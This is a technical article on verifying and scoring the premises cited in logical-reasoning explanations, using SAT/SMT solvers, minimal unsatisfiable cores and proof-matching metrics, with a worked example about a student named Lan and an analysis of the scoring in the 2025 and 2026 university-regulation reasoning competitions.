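| Solver times out, fails or cannot read the formulas | | | Unresolved |

Some systems don't check whether the premises are consistent with each other. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that tests whether the premises contradict the negated claim, then whether they contradict the claim itself, and answers Uncertain if they contradict neither. Under this test, contradictory premises entail any claim in the question.

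The cited premises can be consistent even if the full list is not. Suppose we add two premises to the list: students with unpaid fees may not graduate, and Lan has unpaid fees. Premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 are consistent and entail that Lan may graduate. The two new premises are also consistent and entail that Lan may not graduate. Each citation passes every test on its own, so the conflict appears only when the whole list is checked. Wu and colleagues discard a question if the premises of its different proofs can't all be true together. A university can't discard its regulations, so a system that finds such a conflict should report it instead of citing one side.

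### Unsatisfiable cores

A solver can also find a sufficient citation itself. The checker gives it all six premises, each with a label, and the negated conclusion. When the result is "unsatisfiable", Z3 can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the labelled formulas that is unsatisfiable on its own. The premises in the core are sufficient for the conclusion, provided they are consistent. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) also uses cores to find which of a language model's answers to related questions can't all be true.

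If ¬C is also labelled and the core omits it, the premises contradict each other on their own. The documentation of Alloy, a tool for analysing formal specifications, recommends using cores to detect assertions that are only vacuously true. A core that includes ¬C doesn't show that the premises are consistent, because the input may contain other contradictions, so the separate consistency run is still needed.

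A core may contain more premises than necessary. Z3's *Add note about minimized unsat cores to C API docs* explains that the solver does not minimize cores by default. Two settings turn minimization on, but it requires more computation. A core can include extra premises because it records what was used in one particular refutation, which may contain unnecessary steps. For example, a simple solver might consider two cases for Lan. If Lan passes the course, premise 2 contradicts the negated conclusion, and if Lan doesn't, premises 3, 4 and 5 contradict it. The solver might report all four premises, although premise 2 is unnecessary because the other three contradict the negated conclusion whether or not Lan passes. Z3 would probably avoid this unnecessary step, but avoiding all such steps can be hard with long lists of rules.

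Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, in *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT*, reported in 2016 that no publicly available solver of Z3's type produced a minimal core. The standard remedy is deletion:

1. Take a sufficient set and remove one premise.
2. Run the solver on the rest with ¬C. If the result is still "unsatisfiable", leave the premise out for good. If not, put it back.
3. Do the same for each remaining premise.

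The solver starts with all six of Lan's premises and tests in order whether each can be removed. Premise 1 can be removed because the conclusion still follows using premise 3, and then premise 2 can be removed too. Premise 3 must stay because premises 4, 5 and 6 prove nothing about graduation. Premises 4 and 5 also stay, and 6 is removed, which leaves {3, 4, 5}. If the solver goes from 6 down to 1 instead, it tests premise 3 while 1 and 2 are still in the set, so 3 is removed and 1 and 2 stay, which leaves {1, 2, 4, 5}.

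A single pass is enough because if removing a premise broke the entailment once, removing it later from a smaller set would break it too. If a run times out, the checker can keep the premise being tested, but it should not then report the result as minimal.

A minimal core stops being a core if any member is removed, while a minimum core has the fewest members possible, according to the page for Technion's *HaifaHSmtMuc (HSmtMuc)*, a program that extracts minimal cores. Both of Lan's sets are minimal, but only {3, 4, 5} is minimum. The smaller set is not necessarily a better citation, because a student who wants to know why the lab exam matters may learn more from the proof that mentions the course.

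The check should delete whole numbered premises rather than individual formulas. A solver may split "Lan passed the lab exam and submitted the report" into two formulas and need only one of them, but an explanation can cite only the whole sentence. Guthmann and colleagues call a core that is minimal in this sense "group-minimal".

### Listing all minimal sets

Checking one citation doesn't require knowing the others, because the two tests treat {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} alike. The full list is needed when a dataset has to store every acceptable citation, or when someone wants to know every way the answer follows. Researchers who work with ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a field) have the same problem. They call a minimal set of statements that entails a consequence a "justification". *Axiom Pinpointing* (2020) notes that the simplest way to find one justification, or all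 of them, is to run the entailment check repeatedly.

Lan's six premises have 64 subsets, so trying them all is feasible. But the longest record in the XAI Challenge's training data has 36 premises, which have about 69 billion subsets.

Better methods use the connection between the premises that prove an answer and those whose removal would break the proof. A correction set is a minimal set of premises whose removal from the list destroys the entailment. For Lan's graduation, the correction sets are {4}, {5}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Each minimal sufficient set must contain at least one member of every correction set, because otherwise the entailment would still hold after that correction set was removed. For Lan, such a set must contain 4 and 5, plus either 3 or both 1 and 2. This gives exactly the two minimal sufficient sets, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025)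 states the general rule that the minimal unsatisfiable subsets of a formula are the minimal sets that overlap with all its correction sets.

The CAMUS algorithm applies this rule in two phases, first listing all the correction sets and then combining them. According to *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration* (2016), the number of correction sets can grow exponentially, and CAMUS produces no minimal set until it has found them all. A later algorithm, MARCO, produces minimal sets during its search. It repeatedly picks one of the largest subsets it hasn't ruled out and runs the solver on it. If the subset entails the conclusion, MARCO shrinks it to a minimal set and rules out every set that contains that minimal set. If the subset doesn't entail the conclusion, MARCO rules out all its subsets.

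For Lan, MARCO would start with all six premises and might shrink them to {3, 4, 5}. The largest unsettled subsets would then be the three that leave out just one of premises 3, 4 and 5. The one without premise 3 shrinks to {1, 2, 4, 5}, and the other two don't entail the conclusion. The last two subsets to check, {2, 4, 5, 6} and {1, 4, 5, 6}, don't entail the conclusion either. With shrinking by deletion, the search takes 17 solver runs instead of 64.

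The saving is limited because the number of minimal sets can itself grow exponentially. *Tunable Online MUS/MSS Enumeration* cites a comparison in which CAMUS was faster when a complete list was feasible. When it wasn't, MARCO still found some minimal sets, while CAMUS often found none. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) points out that much of MARCO's work is shrinking very large sets, and proposes an algorithm that looks for smaller sets to start from. Any of these methods should be adequate for a page of regulations, but for a complete rulebook it is more realistic to collect minimal sets until time runs out and record that the list may be incomplete.

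### Scoring against stored premise numbers

Many evaluations don't use a solver. They compare the set of cited premises, P, with a stored set, G. Exact match is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 otherwise. The other common measures give partial credit:

- precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|, the share of cited premises that are in the stored set
- recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|, the share of stored premises that the system cited
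- F1 = 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

Here |P| is the number of premises in P, and P ∩ G contains the premises that are in both sets. Suppose that the dataset stores only {1, 2, 4, 5} for Lan's question. Different citations then score as follows:

| Citation | Sufficient | Minimal | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
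| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | No | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1, 2, 4 | No | No | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | No | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4, 5 | No | No | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

A flawless citation has the lowest F1, lower even than {4, 5}, which contains no rule about graduation. The citation {1, 2, 4}, which doesn't prove the answer, scores higher than the list of all six premises, which does.

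Two faults cause this. The first is the missing alternative, which storing both minimal sets and keeping the better score fixes, since {3, 4, 5} then gets 1.00. The second is that F1 gives credit for partial overlap, although a proof with one premise missing is not a proof, so {1, 2, 4} still gets 0.86. This problem grows with the length of the proof. Leaving out one of n necessary premises gives an F1 of 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is 0.86 for four premises and 0.95 for ten. Giving recall more weight, as the F2 score does, helps only a little. It puts all six premises (0.91) above {1, 2, 4} (0.79), but {3, 4, 5} still comes last with 0.53.

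Alternative proofs are common enough to matter. In *multiPRover*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) found more than one correct proof for about 13% of questions in the RuleTaker set with depths up to 5, and for 23% of the questions at depth 5. In the XAI Challenge data, Nguyen and colleagues derived some premises from others, as Lan's premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. Each question in their sample record has only one list of supporting premises, so a system that cites a derived premise where the list has the original ones would lose points for a valid citation.

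If reliable formulas are available, it is better to run the consistency and sufficiency tests first, give no credit to a citation that fails, and then count the unnecessary premises in those that pass. Without formulas, the fairest option is to use the best score over all known minimal sets and report precision and recall separately. F1 is still useful during development because it can distinguish a system that usually misses one premise from one that cites at random. It also does not require a formal translation, which can be wrong. Tran and colleagues report that the second edition of the university-rules competition used F1 for its premise score.

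Precision and recall also show whether a system tends to cite too many premises or too few, which the combined figure does not. *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) examined the depth-5 questions for which its model picked the wrong set of facts and rules. In 42% of these, the model chose only part of a stored set, and in 25% it chose a stored set plus extra sentences. Ryu and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their earlier program, where 48.3% of the reconstructed arguments contained unnecessary premises and 20.0% lacked an essential one. They therefore score "completeness" (no essential premise is missing) separately from "parsimony" (no premise is unnecessary).

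### Scoring whole proofs

A list of premise numbers doesn't record how the premises fit together. The datasets with stored proofs therefore have scores for structure as well.

PRover, a model that answers RuleTaker questions and produces proofs, represents a proof as a graph. The nodes are the facts and rules. An arrow (an "edge") runs from a fact to the rule that uses it, or from one rule to another that uses its result. Lan's two-step proof has the nodes 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the arrows 4→1, 5→1 and 1→2. The short proof has the nodes 3, 4 and 5 and the arrows 4→3 and 5→3. Saha, Ghosh and colleagues report four scores, each a percentage of questions:

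- Node accuracy: the set of nodes is exactly right.
- Edge accuracy: the set of arrows is exactly right.
- Proof accuracy: the whole graph is exactly right.
- Full accuracy: the graph and the answer are both right.

If a question has several stored proofs, matching any one of them earns full credit. Node accuracy thus requires an exact match on citations without penalizing a valid alternative such as {3, 4, 5}. On the RuleTaker test set with depths up to 5, PRover got 99.3% of answers, 89.2% of node sets and 87.1% of whole proofs right. On the depth-5 questions, it got 76.0% of node sets and 65.1% of whole proofs right. It found, on average, six of the seven arrows in a depth-5 proof, so a score with partial credit would have been much higher.

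Tafjord and colleagues applied the same strict rule to ProofWriter, giving a proof zero unless it exactly matched a stored proof. Their model got 96.2% of proofs right on the same test set, and 86.4% at depth 5. To compare it fairly with PRover, which doesn't generate intermediate conclusions, they ignored those conclusions, so a proof could get full marks even if it stated one wrongly. Strict matching is reasonable here because the dataset stores all the proofs. If it stored only one per question, strict matching would be as unfair as exact match on a single list.

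The multiPRover model has the harder task of producing every proof of an answer. Its proof precision is the share of its proofs that match a stored one, and its proof recall is the share of stored proofs that it finds. If a system gives only the short proof of Lan's graduation, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. A system that gives one correct proof for every answer would reach a recall of only 92% on the depth-5 set. Recall measures how thoroughly a system searches for alternative proofs, so low recall is not a fault when explaining an answer to a student, who needs only one good proof.

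EntailmentBank's trees contain intermediate conclusions in free text, so its scoring program first has to match the nodes of the two trees. It matches facts by their labels and intermediate conclusions by how far the facts beneath them overlap. It then computes three F1 scores:

- Leaves: whether the tree uses the right facts.
- Steps: whether each step has exactly the same inputs as the matching step in the stored tree.
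- Intermediates: whether each intermediate conclusion means roughly the same as the stored one, according to BLEURT, a trained measure of sentence similarity.

Each also has an "AllCorrect" version, which is 1 only if that part of the tree is perfect. An overall score is 1 only if all three AllCorrect scores are 1. The dataset's first baseline model, given exactly the right facts and needing only to arrange them, had an F1 of 99.0% for leaves and 51.5% for steps. A good score for citations is therefore weak evidence that the steps are correct.

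Some of the gap comes from the scoring. Suppose the stored tree for Lan has the usual two steps, and a system splits the first one in two, as a P-FOLIO annotator would. Its leaves match the stored tree's exactly, but only the last of its three steps matches a stored step, so the steps get an F1 of 0.40 even though all of them are valid.

EntailmentBank removes alternative facts. In the hardest version of its task, a system searches a large collection of facts, which for each question excludes sentences that closely resemble those in the stored tree. For Lan, this would mean deleting premise 3 so that only one proof remains. Removing alternatives makes the score fairer, but it isn't an option for real regulations, where redundant rules are common and the system has to work with all of them.

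### Uncertain answers and answers that rest on absence

None of these methods works directly for an Uncertain answer, such as the one about Lan and the seminar, because there is no minimal sufficient set to cite. The F1 score then depends on an arbitrary choice of which premises to store in the dataset. If the stored list is empty, a system that helpfully cites premise 6 gets a precision of 0, and one that cites nothing gets 0/0, which the evaluator has to define as full marks. If the stored list is {6}, a system that cites nothing scores 0.

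A pair of situations can support an Uncertain answer. In both, all six premises are true and Lan may graduate. In the first, Lan holds a scholarship and attends a seminar, and in the second, Lan does neither. Together they show that the premises neither prove nor disprove the statement. The solver finds such situations when it runs its two tests, because a "satisfiable" result can come with an example, called a model. A model that makes the premises true and the statement false is a countermodel. A checker can then evaluate the six formulas in each situation without searching for a proof, and a student can read the two situations without knowing any logic.

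Both situations must make every premise on the list true, including those the explanation doesn't mention. A system that used only premises 1, 2 and 4 could construct one situation where Lan may graduate and one where Lan may not, and would wrongly answer Uncertain. An Uncertain answer therefore always depends on the whole list, even though a True answer can follow from part of it. Ganguly and colleagues keep "unresolved" separate from "possible but not forced" because a timeout is not evidence of uncertainty.

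Citing all six premises would be logically accurate but of little use to Lan. It is more helpful to cite the premises that come closest to an answer and name what is missing: "Scholarship holders attend a seminar (6), but nothing here establishes whether Lan holds a scholarship." A solver can confirm that premise 6 and the missing fact together entail that Lan attends, and that neither does so alone. The missing fact must also be consistent with all six premises, because contradictory premises entail every statement.

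Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to find such facts in open-world ProofWriter questions. Given an unprovable statement, it had to list every fact that would by itself make the statement provable, apart from the statement itself. Its list was exactly right for 94.5% of test questions with theories like those it had trained on. It did less well on some hand-written rules about electric circuits, with an F1 of 64% on the worst set. Sometimes no single fact is enough. For example, a "No" to the seminar question needs two more premises, one about Lan's lack of a scholarship and one that excludes everyone else from the seminar.

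In a closed world those two missing premises become assumptions, and the datasets store different things as the proof of an answer that rests on them. For a statement that can't be derived, PRover's data contain the shallowest branch of the failed search, which for Lan would lead through premise 6 to the scholarship that nobody has recorded. ProofWriter's data contain only "None". The two also differ when a successful proof relies on the absence of a fact. PRover merges all such absences into a single node, so a proof can get full marks without showing which absence it relied on, whereas ProofWriter's proofs list each one.

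For university rules, it makes sense to write out the assumptions and number them separately, for example A1, "Lan holds no scholarship, because the list of holders does not include Lan", and A2, "Only scholarship holders attend a seminar". The explanation can then cite A1 and A2, and the sufficiency and necessity tests still work. But the solver can't confirm the assumptions from the cited premises because, as Tafjord and colleagues note, checking that something is absent requires the full set of facts and rules. A checker therefore has to go back to the complete list and repeat the check whenever the list changes. Numbering the assumptions also gives Lan a specific claim to contest if the scholarship office forgot to add a name.

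## How two competitions scored premise citations

Exact match and F1 can give the same citation very different scores. URA, a research group at Ho Chi Minh City University of Technology, has used both in competitions on university rules: the XAI Challenge in 2025 and its second edition, EXACT 2026. The first edition used exact match, so a system earned nothing for a question unless its premise numbers matched the stored ones exactly. The second used F1, which allowed partial credit, according to one of the finalists. That finalist also published separate scores for answers and premises, so readers can check where it lost more points.

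### The 2025 questions

Nguyen and colleagues made the 2025 data in three stages. A program built on Z3 generated premises as formulas, ChatGPT translated them into English, and trained university students reviewed and edited the results. The finished set has 481 training records and 50 test records, each with a list of premises and one or more questions.

The generator makes three kinds of premises. It creates the original ones by picking inference rules at random. It then derives a new premise from two existing ones, and repeats this as often as requested. Finally, it adds unrelated premises. Z3 checks every premise, and the program keeps only those that are valid and not duplicates. Lan's list also has all three kinds, with premise 3 derived and premise 6 unrelated.

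The test records are shorter than the training records, with an average of 6 premises instead of 10 and at most 6 inference steps instead of 20. But teams had few examples of questions with numeric answers, such as a total of credits, which appear in 16 of the 50 test records but only 16 of the 481 training records.

Each system had 60 seconds per question. The organisers did not penalise the use of open-source language models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, but they ranked submissions lower if they were built entirely on proprietary models. The results therefore mostly reflect what small models could do.

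### Full marks or nothing

Let P1 be 1 if the answer matches the stored answer and 0 otherwise. Let P2 be the exact-match score for the premise numbers, also 1 or 0. In the selection round, which chose the five finalists, the score for a question was

0.5 × P1 + 0.5 × P2, but 0 if P1 × P2 = 0.

A system gets 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, because the condition at the end cancels the half point that the first part seems to give for a correct answer with a wrong citation. The two weights therefore make no difference. If the stored citation for Lan's question is {1, 2, 4, 5}, a system that answers "Yes" and cites {3, 4, 5} scores 0, the same as one that answers "No" and cites nothing.

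Requiring an exact match with the expected premises limits how much a system can score by guessing on yes-or-no questions, where guesses are often right. But the requirement is fair only if no other citation is correct.

The text of the explanation did not count in the selection round. In the final, a panel of professors gave it a mark, P3, between 0 and 1. The score for a question became 0.5 × P1 + 0.3 × P2 + 0.2 × P3, with the same condition. A clear explanation of a valid proof could still score 0 if the proof used premises other than the stored ones.

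### More than one correct citation

Nguyen and colleagues defend exact match by arguing that each question has exactly one minimal set of supporting premises. This is doubtful because their generator adds derived premises.

If a minimal sufficient set contains a derived premise, and the record also contains the two premises it came from, the question has at least two correct citations. Replacing the derived premise with its two sources gives a set that still entails the answer, and removing any unnecessary premises from that set leaves a second minimal sufficient set, without the derived premise. Replacing source premises with a derived one can also produce a second correct citation when the derived premise offers a shortcut, as premise 3 does for Lan.

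The published procedure checks premises one at a time and has no step that looks for a second supporting set. The student reviewers may have removed some questions that have one, but Nguyen and colleagues describe the reviewers' job as checking clarity, factual accuracy and context. It is unknown how many of the 50 test questions have a second correct citation. Every record includes formulas, so they could be counted by running a solver.

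The assumption also fails for Uncertain answers, which have no minimal sufficient set.

### What the 2025 scores measure

The competition attracted 28 teams with 107 members. The selection round had two phases, with feedback and two days for improvements in between. These are the results of the five finalists:

| Team | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Selection score | Rank after selection | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
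| A | 19.90 | 21.00 | 20.34 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 19.10 | 22.05 | 20.28 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 13.85 | 25.80 | 18.63 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 17.60 | 18.45 | 17.94 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 18.45 | 16.65 | 17.73 | 5 | 3 |

It is tempting to read 19.90 as about 20 questions right out of 50. But under the all-or-nothing rule the number of points from questions has to be a whole number, and most of these scores are not. The explanation is in the formula for the selection score:

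0.6 × (0.7 × questions in phase 1 + 0.3 × bonus) + 0.4 × (0.9 × questions in phase 2 + 0.1 × bonus)

Each phase had a separate bonus for teams that reported faults in the dataset, such as annotation errors and ambiguous premises. For all five teams, the published selection score is exactly 0.6 times the phase 1 score plus 0.4 times the phase 2 score. For Team A, for example, 0.6 × 19.90 + 0.4 × 21.00 = 20.34. The published phase scores therefore already include the bonus.

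Nguyen and colleagues don't publish the bonuses or their scale, so we can only calculate an upper limit on the number of correct questions. If no bonus was negative, Team A got at most 28 questions fully right in phase 1, because 19.90 / 0.7 is about 28.4. Team C also got at most 28 fully right in phase 2. The true numbers could be well below that.

This affects two of Nguyen and colleagues' conclusions. They describe the best selection score, 20.34, as less than half the maximum of 50. A system that got all 50 questions right in both phases but earned no bonus would score 39, and 20.34 is 52% of that. The scores are still modest, but less so than they look against 50.

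They also report that Team C raised its score by nearly 86% between the phases. Some of that increase may come from the change in weights, since raising the weight on a system's questions from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase its score by 29% if the system were unchanged and received no bonus. Both phases also seem to have used the same 50 test questions, so teams were improving their systems after feedback on questions they would face again.

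The published scores also combine answers and premises. A team that often cited the wrong premises for correct answers would look the same as one that often got the answers wrong, so the 2025 results can't show which part of the task was harder.

The final had only five questions, plus a presentation. Its formula gives the system and the presentation equal weights, but the system's score runs from 0 to 5 and the presentation's only goes up to 1. If the formula is taken literally, the best possible presentation adds 0.4 points more to the final score than the worst, as much as a system earned for one question with the right answer and premises but no marks for the explanation. One question could therefore easily change the ranking. Team E rose from fifth to third, although the commentary on the results says it kept its rank.

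### Four kinds of system

Nguyen and colleagues describe four designs among the finalists:

- Several small language models worked with Z3. One parsed the premises, another ran the logical inference through the solver, and a third wrote the explanation.
- Other teams relied on prompts, with a template for each question type that told a small model to pick out the relevant premises and reason step by step.
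- One team wrote a rulebase of educational policies in Python. Its system searched for rules by keyword or meaning, passed them to Z3, and turned the solver's steps into an explanation. It did well on questions that closely followed regulations and worse on loosely worded ones.
- Another system trained separate models to find the answer, select the premises and write the explanation.

They credit first place to the design with several models and Z3. URA's *Recap of the XAI Challenge at IJCNN 2025* (2025) names the winning team as Stubborn Strawberries. A copy of the team's documentation, *SymbCoT*, describes a rather different system, in which language models plan the reasoning and then apply 16 named inference rules, with no mention of Z3. The documentation may cover a version from outside the competition, since one of the two models it lists has 32 billion parameters, far above the limit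 for avoiding a penalty. Until someone explains the difference, the win is weak evidence that a solver helps with citations.

### Partial credit in 2026

The criteria for EXACT 2026 changed before the competition. An early draft of the call, URA's *The 2nd Challenge*, required every system to return a list of the relevant premises, and identifying those premises was one of the three criteria. On the official page, HCMUT replaced that criterion with the quality of the explanation and made the list optional, though including it could help a team show the judges depth of reasoning. The weights and final format were still to be announced at the kick-off workshop.

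Tran and colleagues, whose team CoTu finished third, describe rules that made premises important again. On questions about regulations, P1 was again 1 or 0 for the answer, but P2 was now the F1 score between the cited premise numbers and the stored ones. The score for a question in the two automatic rounds was

0.5 × P1 + 0.5 × P2 + time bonus.

The time bonus applied only to correct answers and was at most 0.1. A correct answer that took 12 of the permitted 60 seconds earned a bonus of 0.08. A second set of questions, on physics, had no premises, so only the answer counted.

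Lan's question illustrates the difference from 2025. Suppose the stored answer is Yes and the stored citation is {1, 2, 4, 5}.

| Answer | Premises cited | 2025 selection round | 2026, without time bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Yes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Yes | 4, 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Yes | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.79 |
| No | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The 2026 rule penalizes the valid citation {3, 4, 5} much less, though F1 still scores it lower than {4, 5}. The rule also gives half a point for citing the right premises but drawing the wrong conclusion from them.

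The source of the stored numbers is less clear than in 2025. The sample record on HCMUT's page has no separate list of supporting premises, only explanations that mention them by number. It has two questions about a curriculum. Both answers rest on the conclusion that the curriculum enhances critical thinking, and that conclusion needs all six premises. One explanation cites all six by number, but the other cites five by number and refers to the sixth only as "faculty priorities". A stored list copied from the second explanation would omit the sixth premise, so a system that cited all six would lose points.

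### CoTu's system

CoTu used GRM-2.5, a language model with 4 billion parameters, half the permitted maximum. For a question about regulations, the model writes a Python program that encodes the premises and the question for Z3, and the answer comes from the solver's result. If the program doesn't run, the model can rewrite it up to twice. If there is still no answer after 54 seconds, the system takes a majority vote among three quicker attempts and breaks ties by choosing the answer that cites the fewest premises.

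The language model also writes the final output, including the premise numbers. If the formulas are right, Z3 makes the answer reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the citation is correct. A solver can supply premise numbers itself, and Tran and colleagues suggest linking the formulas more closely to the cited numbers as one way to improve the system.

Between the two automatic rounds, CoTu replaced the original model with a version trained on 1,055 regulation questions. These included 722 from the official data and 333 new open-ended questions whose answers Z3 had confirmed. A filter had already removed 86 other official questions for problems such as undefined symbols. The smaller model was trained to imitate worked reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model.

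The system answered all 55 physics questions correctly over the three rounds. It ranked fourth of 50 in the first round and sixth of 35 in the second. In the final, it had the highest technical score, 13.44 out of 15, which included 3.20 out of 4 from experts who judged the depth of its reasoning. The team scored 8.80 out of 15 for its presentation and finished third overall.

The results on regulations were less clear. CoTu's paper seems to be the only public account of them so far. The table below shows points before the competition halved them, with one point per question for the answer and one for the premises. The points for the final follow from CoTu's score of 10.24 out of 11 across both kinds of questions.

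| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation questions | 25 | 25 | 6 |
| Answer and premises right | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| Answer right, premises wrong | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Points for answers | 21.00 | 22.00 | 5.00 |
| Points for premises | 21.48 | 24.20 | 5.48 |
| Points lost on answers | 4.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Points lost on premises | 3.52 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Under the 2025 rule, the same output would have scored 11 out of 25 instead of 21.24 in the first round, and 20 instead of 23.10 in the second. Judged by its first-round score, the system would appear to fail more often than it succeeds, rather than to be nearly finished.

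### Wrong answers cost more than wrong premises

Tran and colleagues conclude that the system's main weakness is selecting premises rather than deducing the answer. It made more selection mistakes than deduction mistakes in the first round (10 against 4) and the final (3 against 1), but not in the second round (2 against 3).

Tran and colleagues write that most of the score lost in the first round was for premises, but by their totals the system lost 4.00 points on answers and 3.52 on premises. Premises didn't account for most of the points lost in any other round either. A wrong answer loses a whole point, while a wrong citation usually overlaps with the stored one and loses much less. Even if all 3.52 points were lost on the 10 questions with correct answers, the average loss on each would be only 0.35.

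The first round is close to a tie because the gap is worth less than one question. The gap is clearer in the second round, with 3.00 points lost on answers and 0.80 on premises. Wrong answers also lost the time bonus, which widens the gap slightly.

Whether premise selection is the main weakness therefore depends on how heavily a near miss should be penalized. Under the 2025 rule, the premises alone accounted for 10 of the 14 questions lost in the first round, so CoTu's conclusion would be right for that round. That rule makes sense for someone who wants every citation to be a complete proof, but a student deciding whether to register for graduation would probably care more about the four wrong answers.

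In the second round, the system earned 24.20 points for premises. The 22 questions it answered correctly could contribute at most 22 points, so at least 2.20 came from the three it got wrong, an average F1 of at least 0.73. On those three, it mostly cited the right premises but still reached the wrong answer. Z3 rarely makes mistakes in deduction, so the most likely cause is errors in the formulas. Tran and colleagues note that one wrongly encoded premise can change the solver's result.

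They also suggest that the extra training helped mainly with premises, because the premise score rose by 2.72 points between the rounds and the answer score by only 1.00. That may be right, but the two rounds used different questions, and CoTu changed other parts of the system at the same time. In the first round, the main method was too slow for 5 of the 25 answers, which came from the quick majority vote instead. No answers came from that vote in the second round, and this change alone could account for some of the improvement in citations.

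Some of the 15 citations counted as wrong may have been valid. Tran and colleagues score a citation as an error when it differs from the stored list, and they don't report whether the cited premises entailed the answer. Running the sufficiency and necessity tests on those 15 citations would separate the mistakes from valid proofs missing from the stored data.

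## Checking each step with a parser or a solver

The sufficiency and necessity tests cover only the list of cited premises, so they miss the invalid step in which Lan passes the lab exam "and so passes the course". A checker has to test each step separately to find it.

### The procedure

1. Split the explanation into steps, each with one claim and the reasons for it.
2. Read the support of each step, which can include premises and earlier steps.
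3. Reject references that are missing (a number that isn't on the list), circular (a step that relies on itself, directly or through other steps) or forward (a step that cites a later one).
4. Translate the claim and its support into formulas.
5. Test the claim against that support alone. The support must be satisfiable, and the support together with the negated claim must be unsatisfiable.
6. Test whether the last step gives the answer. Its claim must entail the statement in the question if the answer is True, and the negation of the statement if the answer is False.

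The solver can't replace the reference check, because it can accept circular explanations. Suppose step 1 says "Lan passes the course" and cites step 2, while step 2 says "It is not true that Lan doesn't pass the course" and cites step 1. Each claim entails the other, so both steps pass the solver test without using a single premise. Requiring every reference to point backwards prevents such circles, but it also rejects some harmless explanations, because people often put the conclusion first ("Lan may graduate, because Lan passes the course"). A checker for ordinary prose should therefore put the steps in order before it applies the rule.

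Canoğlu and Qara make explanations easy to split into steps and read by asking the language model for a structured record instead of prose. Each step has an identifier, a claim in plain English, a list of supporting references, the name of an inference rule and a short piece of reasoning. A format specification can require these fields, but it can't require each reference to point to an earlier step, so a program checks this separately. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and one more try. Only 34 of 4,085 responses (0.8%) needed the second try, and two were still unusable afterward.

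The translation must use predicates consistently. If step 1 concludes PassesCourse(lan) and step 2 starts from CompletesCourse(lan), the formulas no longer connect the two steps, even though the English sentences may. One solution is to use a shared vocabulary for the whole explanation. Canoğlu and Qara instead translate each step separately, along with its support. A badly translated premise then affects only the steps that cite it, whereas in a translation of the whole problem it can affect every step. But the same sentence may get one formula as the conclusion of a step and a different one as support for the next.

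### Lan's explanation, step by step

The good explanation passes:

| Step | Support | Claim | Support with negated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Premises 1, 4, 5 | PassesCourse(lan) | Unsatisfiable |
| 2 | Step 1, premise 2 | MayGraduate(lan) | Unsatisfiable |

The support is consistent in both cases. For step 2, the solver takes PassesCourse(lan) as given, and the check doesn't depend on how Lan passed. The last claim is the statement in the question, so the answer True follows.

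In the faulty explanation, step 1 cites only premises 1 and 4. The solver receives these two and the negated claim, ¬PassesCourse(lan), and finds a countermodel, again a world that contains only Lan:

| Formula | Value in the countermodel |
|---|---|
| PassesLab(lan) | True |
| SubmitsReport(lan) | False |
| PassesCourse(lan) | False |

Premises 1 and 4 are true in this world and the claim is false, so the step is invalid. The explanation does not cover the case of a student who never handed in the report.

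This countermodel makes premise 5 false, but premise 5 is on Lan's list. The claim therefore follows from the full list, but the step doesn't cite all the premises it needs. A second run with all six premises separates this fault from a more serious one. If the claim follows from all six, the step has left out some of its support, and an unsatisfiable core can show what to add (here, premise 5). If the claim doesn't follow, adding citations won't repair the step.

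The faulty explanation continues: "Lan also submitted the report (5), and so may graduate (2)." It is unclear what this step cites. If it cites only premises 2 and 5, the step is invalid, because Lan could submit the report without passing the course. If "so" also refers to the previous step, the step is valid and premise 5 is unnecessary. Most people would probably read it the second way. A checker that works on prose has to choose one reading and should record which, because the verdict depends on it.

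On the second reading, step 2 passes even though it relies on a step that failed. This is right for a test of individual steps, but the explanation as a whole still doesn't prove that Lan may graduate. The checker should therefore count a claim as established only if its step is valid and every earlier step it cites is established too. Canoğlu and Qara's prover accepted some steps that cited a step it had rejected. These made up 12.8% of the accepted steps on FOLIO, 4.7% on ProverQA and 1.5% on ProofWriter.

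### A parser for simple English

The first large check of this kind, on PrOntoQA, used no solver and no language model for the translation. Once Saparov and He's parser had turned a sentence of a model's reasoning into a formula, their program looked for a way to derive that formula from the given sentences and the earlier steps. The models didn't cite premises by number, so the program tested each step against everything available at that point. It classified steps in three ways:

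- Valid or invalid: whether the claim follows. Saparov and He also separated steps that use the dataset's own pattern of inference from steps that are valid by some other rule, such as joining two general statements into a third.
- Atomic or skipping: whether the claim takes one inference or several.
- Useful or misleading: whether the step leads towards the goal. A misleading step is valid and starts from something in the correct proof, but its conclusion is not part of that proof.

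An entailment test gives only the first of these. Suppose premise 3 is missing from Lan's list and an explanation goes straight from premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 to "Lan may graduate". A solver accepts this as a single valid step. The parser-based check would also record that the step skips the course, which helps if a student has to follow the explanation.

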